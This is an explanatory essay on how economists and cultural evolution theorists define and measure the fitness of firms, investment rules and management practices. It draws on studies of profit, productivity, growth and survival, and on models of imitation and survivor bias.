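In asset markets, success can mean holding a growing share of total wealth, even if nobody goes bankrupt. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked which investment rule would do best by this measure.

Suppose one asset pays $1 after a wet year and nothing after a dry one, another does the reverse, and 60% of years are wet. Each year, Anna puts 60% of her money into the wet-year asset and 40% into the dry-year asset. Ben splits his money 90/10. If both assets cost 50 cents, putting everything into the wet-year asset maximises expected profit, with an average return of 20% a year, against 4% for Anna's split. But anyone who does that loses everything in the first dry year. Ben's split is close to this extreme but doesn't reach it.

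Anna and Ben pay the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's. A wet year multiplies this ratio by 60/90, or 2/3, and a dry year multiplies it by 40/10, or 4. Ben's wealth rises relative to Anna's in most years, but six wet years and four dry ones together multiply the ratio by (2/3)⁶ × 4⁴, which is about 22.

In general, if state s has probability pₛ, and Anna and Ben put shares aₛ and bₛ of their money into the asset that pays in that state, then

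average yearly growth in log(Anna's wealth/Ben's wealth) = Σ pₛ log(aₛ/bₛ)

Anna maximises Σ pₛ log aₛ by matching her shares to the true probabilities. This also maximises the expected logarithm of growth, so no other fixed split can do better in the long run, whatever the prices. The logarithm matters because returns multiply from year to year, which is also why the geometric mean governs the long-run growth of a single firm.

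The trader with the most successful rule need not be the best informed. Someone who knows the true odds but always splits her money 50/50 because she dislikes risk will lose ground to someone who wrongly thinks that 62% of years are wet and splits his money 62/38. Summarising Blume and Easley's model, Dutta and Radner write that the most successful rule need not be the one that maximises a trader's utility.

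The comparison above assumes that Anna and Ben reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, but saving matters too. If Anna reinvests 60% each year and spends the rest, while Ben reinvests 90%, Ben's higher saving rate outweighs his worse investments and he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

Blume and Easley took this up in 2006, in a model where traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. They assumed that markets are complete, which means that traders can buy a claim on every possible contingency, and that the total supply of goods is bounded. Each trader buys claims until the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected satisfaction. For two equally patient traders who face the same prices, this implies

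Ben's marginal utility/Anna's marginal utility = k × P(Anna)/P(Ben)

Marginal utility is the satisfaction from a little more consumption, and it rises as consumption falls. P(Anna) and P(Ben) are the probabilities that Anna and Ben assigned in advance to the weather that occurred, and k is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. If Anna thinks that 60% of years are wet and Ben thinks 90%, six wet years and four dry ones again multiply the right-hand side by about 22, this time because of their beliefs rather than their portfolios. As the right-hand side grows without limit, Ben's consumption shrinks towards zero.

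Attitudes to risk no longer decide who survives, because a cautious trader with true beliefs can save more to make up for holding a portfolio that grows more slowly than the log rule would allow. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs outlast those whose beliefs stay wrong, though enough extra patience can compensate for some error. This result can fail if markets are incomplete, because a trader whose false beliefs lead him to save more may drive out one whose beliefs are true.

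### Cause, proxy or definition

Profit can be a cause of fitness, because money pays bills and finances expansion. It can be a proxy for it, if an observer uses profit to estimate a firm's prospects of survival or growth. Or fitness can be defined as profit, so that the firm that earns more counts as fitter.

Alchian treats realised profit as a cause of survival, and Winter treats it as a cause of growth through reinvestment. Penrose emphasises the desire for profit, which leads people to expand their firms. Friedman treats profit maximisation as a proxy that summarises what a firm has to do to survive.

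The later models show where that proxy fails. In Schaffer's model, profit still helps a firm survive, but you can't tell from one firm's profit alone whether it will outlast a rival. In Dutta and Radner's model, retained earnings keep a firm alive, and the payouts that count as profit use them up. Blume and Easley measure success by long-run wealth. Expected profit on the next investment is a poor proxy for it. Expected log growth is a good proxy when traders save at the same rate, but when markets are complete and traders choose how much to save, patience and accurate beliefs matter instead.

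None of these economists needs to define fitness as profit. An investor may reasonably define it that way if she cares about profit, but she would then have to explain high profits by something other than fitness, such as low costs or a good location.

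## Do profit, productivity, growth and survival pick out the same firms?

If profit pays for expansion, profitable firms should grow faster than their rivals and close less often. Economists can test this with tax records and surveys that follow thousands of firms from year to year, and can also test whether growth and survival depend on productivity, which is how much a firm produces from given inputs. The measures pick out the same firms less often than most models of competition imply. Productive firms tend to outlast unproductive ones, but profit predicts growth only weakly, and fast growth can make a new firm more likely to close.

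### From profit to growth

Alex Coad tested the link between profit and growth in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007), using data on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. A simple correlation would be misleading because growth can also raise profit, and good managers may raise both. Coad therefore used system GMM, which allows for lasting differences between firms and uses earlier figures to isolate the part of profit that current growth could not have caused.

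Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that firms with higher past profit later grew faster in sales and staff but slower in value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. They describe the positive effect as small. The negative effect may be partly arithmetic, because value added includes profit. A firm that normally pays 80 in wages and earns 20 in profit has a value added of 100. If profit rises to 40 for one year and then returns to 20, value added rises to 120 and then falls by 17%, so negative growth follows a year of high profit.

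Coad found a strong effect in the other direction, from growth to profit. Edith Penrose had expected fast growth to strain a firm's management and reduce its profits, but in these firms the benefits of growth seem to have outweighed the strain. Coad advised evolutionary economists to treat growth and profit as independent rather than assume that growth rises in proportion to profit.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *The growth-profitability nexus among Swedish SMEs* (2015) covers 26,721 small and medium-sized firms from 2008 to 2011 and reports that profitability raised growth. Dosi and colleagues review studies that found no significant effect among new Spanish manufacturers and a negative one among young listed companies in South Korea. In French and Italian manufacturing, profitability accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in growth rates.

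### A cohort of American start-ups

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri studied US businesses founded in 2004 and followed until 2011. The survey sampled new firms, so it includes those that soon failed, which a sample of established companies would miss. The researchers had usable growth data for 863 firms and survival data for 980. They measured profitability as operating profit divided by sales, and productivity as value added per employee, both relative to the average in the firm's broad industry. They counted only permanent closures as deaths and left out firms that were sold or merged.

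The study measured each variable's importance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. This involved removing variables from the statistical model one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the fit worsened when each was removed. Productivity accounted for 19% to 21% of the variation in sales growth, and profitability for 1.4%. For closures, the figures were about 6% and 0.8%, and the effect of profitability was not statistically significant.

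Nearly all of the 19% to 21% comes from changes in productivity during the period, which makes it weaker support for selection on productivity than it looks, because growth can itself raise productivity. If a two-person design studio increases its sales from $100,000 to $150,000 without new staff, and its bought-in costs rise in proportion, its value added per employee also rises by 50%. Dosi and colleagues accept that such reverse causation would inflate their estimates. A firm's level of productivity, which is closer to what the replicator equation treats as fitness, explained only about 0.1% of the variation in growth.

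The level of productivity mattered for closures. In a given year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. The least profitable fifth also closed more often than the most profitable fifth (9.4% compared with 5.7%), but this difference did not hold up after adjustment for size, industry, location and year. A high profit margin may not keep a small firm open, since some owners close successful businesses by choice.

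### Physical productivity and price

Most studies of productivity lack data on how many units each firm makes, so they use revenue, which reflects price as well as efficiency. A bakery that bakes slowly but has no competitors nearby may look productive because it can charge more.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American factories whose products were nearly uniform, such as concrete, sugar and cardboard boxes. For these products, the manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 recorded quantities as well as revenue. Revenue divided by quantity gives a plant's price. Quantity divided by a combined index of labour, materials, energy and capital gives its physical productivity. The two add up to revenue productivity in logarithms:

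log(revenue productivity) = log(physical productivity) + log(price)

The invented figures below compare a concrete plant in a city full of competitors with one in a remote town. Concrete is expensive to move, so the remote plant can charge more.

| Plant | Tonnes per bundle of inputs | Price per tonne | Revenue per bundle | Profit if a bundle costs $11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 120 | $90 | $10,800 | −$200 |
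| Remote | 100 | $115 | $11,500 | +$500 |

The city plant is 20% more efficient, but it is the one losing money and will probably close. A researcher with only revenue data would conclude that the market had removed the less productive plant.

In Foster and colleagues' data, physical productivity and price had a correlation of −0.54, since plants with low costs can charge less. Revenue productivity rose with price. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. They concluded that markets select on profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency.

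They also concluded that earlier studies had understated the effect of efficiency on survival. If a plant becomes 10% more efficient and cuts its price by 9%, its revenue productivity barely changes. A study based on revenue would show almost no improvement, although the lower price may have attracted enough customers to keep the plant open.

The two studies define profitability differently, so this result need not conflict with the finding that profitability did not help American start-ups survive. Foster and colleagues estimated each plant's efficiency and the demand for its product, rather than looking at firms' profits, and reasoned that a plant stays open when the two together make it worth running. Dosi and colleagues used the profit margin, which is profit as a share of sales. A firm that keeps 50% of sales of $20,000 has a much higher margin than one that keeps 5% of sales of $1 million,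 but it earns a fifth as much.

### Profit first or growth first?

Delmar, McKelvie and Wennberg (2013), in *Untangling the relationships among growth, profitability and survival in new firms*, compared the three measures in one set of new Swedish firms in knowledge-intensive industries between 1995 and 2002. Profitability improved both survival and growth. Growth improved profitability but reduced survival. The effect of profit on growth was weak, and Dosi and colleagues give the correlation between profit and growth as only 0.08.

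A firm that outgrew its rivals was fitter if fitness means growth but, other things being equal, less fit if it means survival. For example, a consultancy that hires ten people for a big contract has to pay them before the client pays, so it may run out of cash while its accounts show a profit.

Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, sorted several thousand Swedish and Australian firms by their growth and profit in the 1990s and tracked their moves between categories over periods of up to three years. Firms that started with high profit and low growth reached high levels of both more often than firms that started with high growth and low profit, and they less often ended up doing badly on both.

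Rivard (2014) applied the same method to small and medium-sized Canadian firms from 2006 to 2011 and published the full set of movements, based on 20,920 yearly observations. The last two columns of the table below add his categories together.

| Position in one year | High on both a year later | Low on both | In a high-profit category | In a high-growth category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High profit, low growth | 30.5% | 16.4% | 57.5% | 35.8% |
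| High growth, low profit | 15.4% | 30.3% | 21.4% | 40.5% |
| Low on both | 15.3% | 33.7% | 20.9% | 38.6% |

Profitable firms were twice as likely as fast-growing ones to be high on both profit and growth a year later, but the last column shows that they were slightly less likely to be growing fast. Their advantage came from staying profitable, as most of them did, while growth hardly carried over from one year to the next. Firms with high growth and low profit were no more likely to become high on both than firms that had been low on both. These figures therefore don't show that profit leads to growth.

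A study of a much larger sample also suggests that growth is short-lived. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, examined 128,368 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2016 and found that firms that had grown without acquisitions later had less of this kind of growth.

Part of the Canadian gap reflects differences between the firms. When Rivard adjusted for debt, wages, size and lasting differences between firms, the advantage of starting with profit fell from 15 percentage points to about 8. He kept only firms with complete records for every year, so his results leave out firms that closed.

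The basic pattern is robust. Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin (2022), in *Questioning the Growth Dogma*, repeated the Davidsson study with close to 40% of the small and medium-sized firms in the European Union. IÉSEG's *Growth or profitability* (2022), a summary from Ben-Hafaïedh's business school, puts the sample at over 650,000 firms between 2011 and 2019 and reports that firms which put profit first were 2.5 times as likely to end up high on both profit and growth. *Is "Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost" a Sound Strategy?*, from Davidsson's university, QUT, says the result held in each of 28 countries and over gaps of one to seven years. It calls the case closed, which is fair as a description of how firms move between categories. Learning whether profit made those firms grow would require breaking down the European figures in the same way as the Canadian ones.

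### Sectors, countries and decades

Among the American start-ups, changes in productivity explained 20% of the variation in growth in low-tech industries but only 11% in high-tech ones. Dosi and colleagues suggest that new products may matter more than low costs in young industries, and that investors may keep innovative firms going until their products reach the market. The gap was smaller between industries with many competitors (20%) and those dominated by a few large firms (17%).

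They also report slightly stronger selection on productivity in services than in manufacturing, but judging by the numbers of observations, they appear to have swapped the two labels in their table. With the labels corrected, changes in productivity explain 23% of the variation in manufacturing and 21% in services.

Differences between countries are larger. Aga and Francis (2017), in *As the market churns*, used World Bank surveys from 47 economies and found that unproductive firms were more likely to close, but that this link was much weaker in poor countries, countries with little foreign trade and countries with cumbersome bankruptcy procedures. Muzi, Jolevski and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity and firm exit during the COVID-19 crisis*, found that firms that were more productive before the crisis were more likely to still be operating up to 18 months after it began.

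Several studies find that rich economies have become worse at moving workers and capital to productive firms. Marginal Revolution's *Lower responsiveness to change is part of America's productivity problem* (2018) quotes research by Ryan Decker and colleagues on how strongly a firm's employment growth depends on its productivity. For young American high-tech firms after 2000, the link was about two thirds as strong as at its 1990s peak, and about half as strong in manufacturing. *Declining job reallocation in Europe* (2025) finds a similar weakening across 19 countries. *Declining and diverging investment responsiveness to firm productivity*, an OECD study of 17 countries from 2003 to 2022, reports that investment in physical assets became much less responsive to productivity after the financial crisis, and that this responsiveness has only partly recovered.

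Japan shows the opposite trend. According to *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, which covers 1999 to 2020, improvement inside large firms drove Japanese productivity growth through the 2000s, but shifts of business between firms have become more important since the 2010s. Japan also has a "negative exit effect", which long puzzled economists, in which the firms that disappear are often more productive than those that stay. Nearly half of this effect comes from productive firms that left through mergers.

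Other recent studies examine whether competition removes bad firms or improves existing ones. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) finds that American car dealerships made better contract choices where competition was stronger. Leaving out the 461 dealerships that closed during the period, about 11% of the total, hardly changed the estimated effect (0.184 against 0.176), so the dealers that stayed in business had improved. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found a similar pattern in French, German, British and American manufacturing. Improvement within firms (the within-firm part of the Price equation) contributed more to productivity growth than the movement of market share between them (the selection part).

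### Why are the correlations so weak?

Market selection may be weak, so that inefficient firms survive while efficient ones stay small. Or selection may be strong, but economists are measuring the wrong thing or measuring it inaccurately. Or several traits may matter at once, so that no single one predicts much.

Selection is somewhat stronger than the low share of explained variation suggests, because that share measures how well we can predict what will happen to a particular firm. Suppose 100 start-ups close at the rate of the least productive fifth, 9.1% a year, and another 100 close at the rate of the most productive fifth, 4.3%. Knowing which group a firm belongs to explains less than 1% of the variation in who closes in a given year. But if those rates persisted for ten years, about 38 of the unproductive firms and 65 of the productive ones would remain, raising the productive share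 from 50% to 63%. That is substantial selection over a decade, though real firms often move up or down the productivity ranking in that time.

The decline in the correlation since 2000 is the best evidence that selection really is weak in some places. A bad measure of fitness would lower the correlation in every decade, so it could explain the decline only if the measure also got worse. It might have, since software and brands are harder to measure than machines, but the OECD result holds after accounting for investment in these intangible assets. The differences between countries are harder to interpret because records may be less accurate in poor countries, which alone would lower the correlation there.

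There is also a good case that bad measurement makes productivity's effect on growth look weaker than it is. Random error in a predictor shrinks its apparent effect, so if half the variation in recorded productivity is noise, a true effect of four percentage points of growth will look like two. Foster and colleagues showed that revenue figures can hide the effect of efficiency. Dosi and colleagues mention a study of compact cars in Germany that measured fitness by price and four product characteristics, and found that market shares moved as the replicator equation predicts. Their own comparison of start-ups with the average of a broad industry may have grouped together firms that never competed.

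A firm's success also depends on its suppliers. In *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021) tested this with data on 56 sectors in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. The productivity of the whole chain, from raw materials to final product, predicted growth better than the final producer's productivity alone. They studied national industries, such as Spanish pharmaceuticals, so the result may not apply to individual firms.

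The relationship between productivity and growth may not be a straight line. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, found that growth in firms' fixed assets rises with labour productivity up to a point and then falls. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it could be close to zero for such a pattern.

Direct evidence shows that several things matter at once. Concrete plants needed both efficiency and demand, and growth helped the profits of new Swedish firms while endangering their survival. Among the American start-ups, owners' characteristics, such as age, education and experience, explained about 11% of the variation in closures, more than productivity did. Debt also matters. *Firm Exit and Financial Frictions* (Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez, 2026) presents a model, built from US census data, in which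 removing the obstacles to borrowing would cut the rate of firm exit from 9.3% to 5.0%. If that is roughly right, many firms that are worth keeping open close because they can't finance themselves through a bad period.

These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the weakness. To separate them, a researcher would need to follow every firm in a narrow market, recording quantities, prices, debts and what happened to each firm that left. If bad measurement is the cause, replacing revenue with quantities and averaging over several years should strengthen the correlation between productivity and success. If several traits matter, efficiency alone will still predict little after that improvement, but efficiency, demand and debt together should predict a good deal. An effect that appears only when the other traits are held constant would suggest confounded selection.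 If all the traits together predict little, selection is probably weak.

A sudden change in competition would provide another test. When a government removes a tariff, inefficient firms lose their protection, but the accuracy of firms' accounts stays about the same. If weak competition had kept the correlation low, the correlation should rise within a few years, and the firms that were least efficient before the change should shrink or close. To avoid a circular explanation, the researcher should also choose her combination of traits using one group of firms and test it on another.

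## What counts as success for a practice that others copy?

Laker Airways began selling cheap, no-frills flights between London and New York in 1977 and went bankrupt in 1982. Other airlines later made no-frills flying an ordinary business. As with the IBM PC, the method did better than the business that introduced it, so the extent of imitation is a measure of the method's success rather than the business's.

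Counting a firm's imitators towards its own fitness can give absurd results. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2019) suggests that Xerox may have been the first company to formalise benchmarking, in which a firm looks for practices that leading firms have in common and adopts some of them. Xerox did this in the late 1970s, when Canon, Fuji and other Japanese rivals were selling cheaper copiers. Benchmarking then became popular enough to be the subject of many how-to manuals, but in an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2004), the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell uses Xerox as an example of a company with poor long-term performance. Imitators can even contribute to an inventor's decline, because a method that every competitor uses no longer gives anyone an advantage.

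### Generations and photocopies

Ramsey and De Block defend the idea of cultural fitness against four objections. One, from Gabora (2011) in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, is that culture has no next generation in which to count offspring, because an idea that seems dead can come back into use. For example, a firm that stopped ranking its staff in 2015 can start again in 2025. Ramsey and De Block reply that fitness doesn't need generations. For species that breed repeatedly, biologists already measure fitness over a period of time, and an economist can likewise compare the share of firms that rank their staff in one year with the share in another.

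Gabora's broader reason for rejecting selection as an explanation of culture is that people usually alter an idea before they pass it on, whereas a rat that loses its tail still has offspring with tails. In the Price equation, these alterations count as change within lineages. If they are large, selection explains little of what happened, but the number of users is still well defined.

Another objection is that culture blurs the line between growth and reproduction. Ramsey and De Block imagine a T-shirt design that sells only 5% of the shirts produced, all to Belgian fans of an arthouse film director, who buy twenty each. If the factory made 10,000 shirts, it sold 500 of them to 25 people. The designer also has drawings, a scan and a backup. Any of these numbers could be used to count the design's offspring. Someone could also raise some of them by photocopying the drawing a hundred times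 a day, without affecting anyone else.

Ramsey and De Block solve this by counting adopters rather than copies, so each organism counts at most once for a given variant. The T-shirt design therefore scores 25. Biologists likewise measure the success of white flowers in foxgloves by the number of plants that have them, not the number of flowers. Extra copies may attract adopters, but they don't count as success themselves. A table tennis player who alternates between two grips counts once for each grip. Ramsey and De Block allow exceptions, such as a study of whether each cigarette smoked in public tempts others to start.

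### Easy to adopt, easy to drop

No single property of a practice determines how many adopters it will have, even if we agree on how to count them. Ramsey and De Block distinguish transmissibility, the chance that someone exposed to a practice adopts it, from retention, which they call stickiness, the chance that an adopter keeps it over a stated period. A practice can score high on one and low on the other, whereas genes hardly vary on either. A given copy of a parent's gene normally has a 50% chance of reaching each child, who then keeps it for life.

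Imagine an industry in which every firm comes across two practices once a year. Each year, 60% of the firms that don't use practice A adopt it, but only 50% of its users keep it. Practice B wins over 20% of non-users and keeps 95% of users. The two don't compete, so a firm can use both. If a is the adoption rate, r the retention rate and p the share of firms now using the practice, then

next year's share = a(1 − p) + rp

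| Year | Firms using A | Firms using B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 54.6% | 46.3% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Long run | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Practice A has three times as many users as B after a year, but B overtakes it in year four. Each practice's share of firms, p, settles when as many firms adopt it as drop it, at p = a/(a + 1 − r), where a is the fraction of non-users who adopt it each year and r is the fraction of users who keep it. B's lead would not show up in a count of new adoptions. In the long run, 27% of all firms adopt A each year and only 4% adopt B, because A keeps losing users who can adopt it again.

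Ramsey and De Block criticise theorists who equate cultural fitness with the chance of being imitated, because that definition ranks A first whatever the period. A later paper, *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species*, defines cultural fitness as learnability, which is also closer to transmissibility than to retention. Yet retention matters a great deal in experiments. According to *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection*, when people can copy others, invent something or carry on as before, they mostly carry on. This inertia helps a practice keep its users but makes new ones harder to win.

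### Can one number rank every practice?

*Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* (Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, 2009) uses a mathematical model to argue that a cultural trait's success depends on how many chances people have to learn. People acquire their genes once, but they can drop a cultural trait and pick it up again, so choosing between two rates is not enough to define its success.

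The two practices above show why the number of chances matters. In an industry where every firm closes after three years and newcomers start with neither practice, an average of 56% of firms use A at the end of each year and 34% use B. In an industry where firms last twenty years, the averages are 55% for A and 68% for B. The ranking reverses even though each practice's adoption and retention rates are the same in both industries.

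Strimling and colleagues find that a single index of success works when individuals can learn many times, whether they learn from parents, other elders or peers. In the example, the ratio a/(1 − r) is 1.2 for A and 4 for B, which ranks the practices correctly in the long run. They argue that when individuals have few chances to learn, such an index may be logically impossible, which would make "cultural fitness" meaningless.

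Ramsey and De Block count two competing variants as equally fit if the two can coexist in a stable mixture. Their example is three versions of a joke, which each person has about three chances to learn. One version is very hard to learn but so funny that nobody forgets it. The other two are moderately funny, and one is easier to learn than the other. The hilarious version might coexist with either of the others, which would make it equal in fitness to both. But the easier of the two moderately funny versions would drive out the harder one, so those two are not equally fit. No three fitness values can fit this pattern, because if one value equals the other two, those two must equal each other.

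Ramsey and De Block reply that biological fitness behaves in the same way. Douglas firs need sunlight, but they can coexist with either hemlock or spruce, which both tolerate shade, in a forest where fires and falling trees keep opening gaps. That doesn't mean hemlock and spruce would be evenly matched against each other. Among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males outcompete blue-throated males, which outcompete yellow-throated males, which in turn outcompete orange-throated males. Biologists still treat fitness as meaningful, but they compare fitness values only within one environment and one set of rivals.

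Anyone who gives this reply keeps the concept but concedes much of what Strimling and colleagues said. They wanted an index that predicts long-term cultural change, and a value that holds for only one set of rivals can't predict what will happen when a new rival arrives. They had not given up on a theory of culture, though. In a press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Enquist says that a theory less tied to biology has a better chance of success.

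Ramsey and De Block also doubt that we have only a few chances to learn many of the things we learn from others. Their doubt is plausible for jokes but less so for organisations, since a firm may choose an accounting system only three or four times in its existence.

Nettle (2017) raises a more practical doubt in *Hanging On To The Edges*, observing that after about forty years of these ideas, social science journals are not full of calculations of cultural fitness. Counting adopters makes such calculations easier, provided that a researcher can identify them.

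### When the adopters are organisations

Ramsey and De Block chose organisms as the unit partly because it is much easier to tell where one organism ends and another begins than where one idea does. They accept that some cases call for a group-level measure. Firms and public bodies seem an obvious case, since a company can adopt an accounting method that no employee would use at home, although organisations are harder to count than people.

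Counting adopters ignores differences in their size. If 90 firms with 10 workers each adopt one payroll system, and 10 firms with 1,000 workers each adopt another, the first has nine times as many adopters, but the second covers about eleven times as many workers. The count also falls by one when two adopters merge, although neither has stopped using the practice.

Growth and reproduction also become hard to separate again. If we count firms, a restaurant chain that opens 500 branches with the same kitchen routine is still one adopter. But Hodgson and Knudsen treat a second plant modelled on the first as copying. Counting branches would fit their view, and would also show when a chain tries the routine in only one kitchen. The right unit depends on whether a study asks how managers choose practices, which suits counting firms, or how people work, which suits counting branches or workers.

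It may also be unclear whether an organisation has adopted a practice. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) argue that organisations adapt practices as they implement them, to suit their technology, culture and internal politics. Two hospitals that report "quality management" may therefore be doing different things. Some organisations adopt a practice in name only, by publishing a policy that staff ignore.

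Counting each adopter once still works for organisations, but only if the researcher specifies what unit counts as an adopter, lists what it must do to qualify, and checks later whether it is still doing so. Asking managers in a survey whether they have "adopted" a practice meets none of these conditions.

### Copying to look respectable

A practice can have many genuine adopters without helping them do their work. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper. Such structures often start as solutions to real problems. In Boxenbaum's explanation of the theory in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, they become "rationalized myths" once people widely believe they are the proper solution. A university might then set up a strategic planning office because serious universities have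 one.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become alike, and described three mechanisms. Governments, funders and powerful customers can make an organisation adopt a particular form as a condition of their support. Managers who are unsure what to do can copy organisations that seem successful or legitimate. Professionals who trained in similar schools bring the same ideas of good practice to every employer. A form can spread through any of these mechanisms without evidence that it makes an organisation more efficient.

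Meyer and Rowan say that adopting a practice for legitimacy brings an organization resources, stability and better prospects of survival. If a ministry funds only universities with planning offices, even an office that does no useful planning may keep a university open. The practice then succeeds if judged by the university's survival or the number of imitators, but not if judged by efficiency.

Staw and Epstein (2000) studied popular management techniques at large American corporations, including teams and total quality management, in which all staff try to keep improving quality. Companies that the press associated with these techniques did not perform better financially, but they had better reputations and their chief executives earned more. Press coverage is an imperfect guide to what a company does, so the techniques may have worked where managers applied them seriously. Still, the result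 shows that managers had a reason to be seen adopting them.

The timing of adoption is another kind of evidence. In a 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found that a city's characteristics predicted early adoption much better than late adoption. They concluded that the early cities were solving local problems, while the later ones adopted the reforms because these had become the accepted way to run a city. But the later cities might also have been learning from the earlier ones' results, and the dates of adoption alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

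### How a useless practice becomes a fad

Managers can also copy a useless practice while sincerely trying to improve results. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models firms that respond to perceived failure by imitating their most successful peers. Its simulations produced waves of adoption even when the innovations were worthless.

Suppose profits in an industry of 100 firms depend on luck, and 30 of the firms use a worthless practice. The year's most profitable firm has a 30% chance of being a user. If it is, some firms that had a bad year copy the practice. Once 50 firms use it, the next winner has a 50% chance of being a user, so the practice is more likely to look successful as it spreads. But it does not prevent bad years, and disappointed users soon abandon it for whatever the latest winner does.

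Strang and Macy found that cycles of adoption and abandonment were most robust when innovations had modest positive effects. A modest benefit makes a few more users successful, which attracts imitators, but it leaves many others disappointed. A practice may therefore have been useful even if it was soon abandoned.

Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, compared the model with reports from managers on benchmarking teams. The managers described looking for solutions to problems, concentrating on performance and drawing on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so Strang and Still revised the model to let firms imitate a corporate elite. Managers may describe their choices as more rational than they were, so their attention to prestige is more telling than the rest of the evidence.

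Consultants can speed up the cycle of management fashions. In the simulations of *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, consultants also copy their most successful peers. Low-quality consultants enter a booming market and worsen the results of the popular innovation, while good ones leave for less crowded niches, where the next fashion begins.

### Learning only from survivors

Denrell identified a different error in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers can observe only the firms that still exist, and the business press focuses on the most successful of those. As a result, a risky practice can look beneficial even if it doesn't improve average performance.

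Suppose 100 firms follow a cautious strategy and each earn $5 million a year, while another 100 follow a risky one. Half of the risky firms earn $25 million, and the other half lose $15 million and close. Both strategies earn $5 million on average. But an observer who looks only at the firms still in business sees 100 cautious firms earning $5 million and 50 risky ones earning $25 million. A magazine's list of the 50 most profitable firms would contain only risky ones.

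The risky strategy can spread as a result. If each failed firm is replaced by a newcomer that copies the leaders, and ten cautious firms also switch every year, all 200 firms will be following the risky strategy after ten years, and 100 of them will fail each year. The strategy is still very successful if success is measured by the number of users.

Krakovsky reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders had persisted after early failures and won support for projects that others doubted. Denrell realised that someone would need the same qualities "to fail spectacularly". Better records of failed firms would help, but he thinks people would still call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not.

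Alchian warned that a long-lived firm may simply have been lucky. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modelled performance as skill plus luck and found that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall. This happens when luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, so that most of the firms left after many rounds have survived because of enormous luck.

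### When imitation does track performance

These models show that copying can go wrong, not that it usually does. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with others that spread inefficient ones. People are probably better at copying when they can see for themselves whether a practice works. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* gives the example of the bow and arrow, which brought its users and their families more food.

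Imitation can also pick out a useful practice when luck hides most of its effect. Suppose half of an industry's firms use a practice that raises the chance of a good year from 50% to 60%, and each year every firm copies a randomly chosen firm that had a good year. About 55% of the firms with good years are users, so any one firm learns very little. But each round multiplies the ratio of users to non-users by 1.2, and after ten years 86% of firms use the practice. The same process would favour Denrell's risky strategy if failures went unseen. Repeated copying spreads whatever produces visible success, so it favours practices that improve performance only when visible success reflects performance.

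The method of copying matters too. Posen and colleagues simulated firms making yes-or-no choices in groups, where a firm benefits from a group only if it gets every choice right. A leading firm can therefore have some bad practices. When the same practices suited every firm, benchmarking did worse than copying some practices of the best firm, because benchmarking favours whatever is common among the leaders, including their mistakes. When different markets needed different practices, benchmarking did better, because it led firms to copy rivals in their own market.

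*Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) reports another simulation, in which copying top performers works better when the leader keeps changing. If one firm stays ahead for years, everyone copies its practices, whereas a succession of leaders exposes imitators to a wider range. Competition between evenly matched firms can therefore make imitation more useful even if it doesn't make any firm try harder.

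An experiment gives more direct evidence that some widely used practices work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants in India free consulting on adopting standard methods of quality control, maintenance and stock-keeping. In 2013 they reported that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Random choice rules out the possibility that only well-run plants adopted the methods, and the researchers did not have to limit their study to firms that had survived. When the researchers returned about eight years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices but were still better managed than the comparison plants. Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had spread to other firms in the study, which shows that a practice can make its users more productive and still attract few imitators.

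## How can the fitness of a technology be measured?

A technology is often easier to count than a management practice, because someone usually makes it and sells it. But sales and other records allow at least five counts of its success:

- Units sold: the number that buyers take in a year.
- Units in use: everything sold so far minus what owners have scrapped.
- Users: the people who operate it, who may share one unit or own several.
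- Share of new purchases: its portion of a year's sales among all technologies that do the same job.
- Later designs: the newer technologies that build on it.

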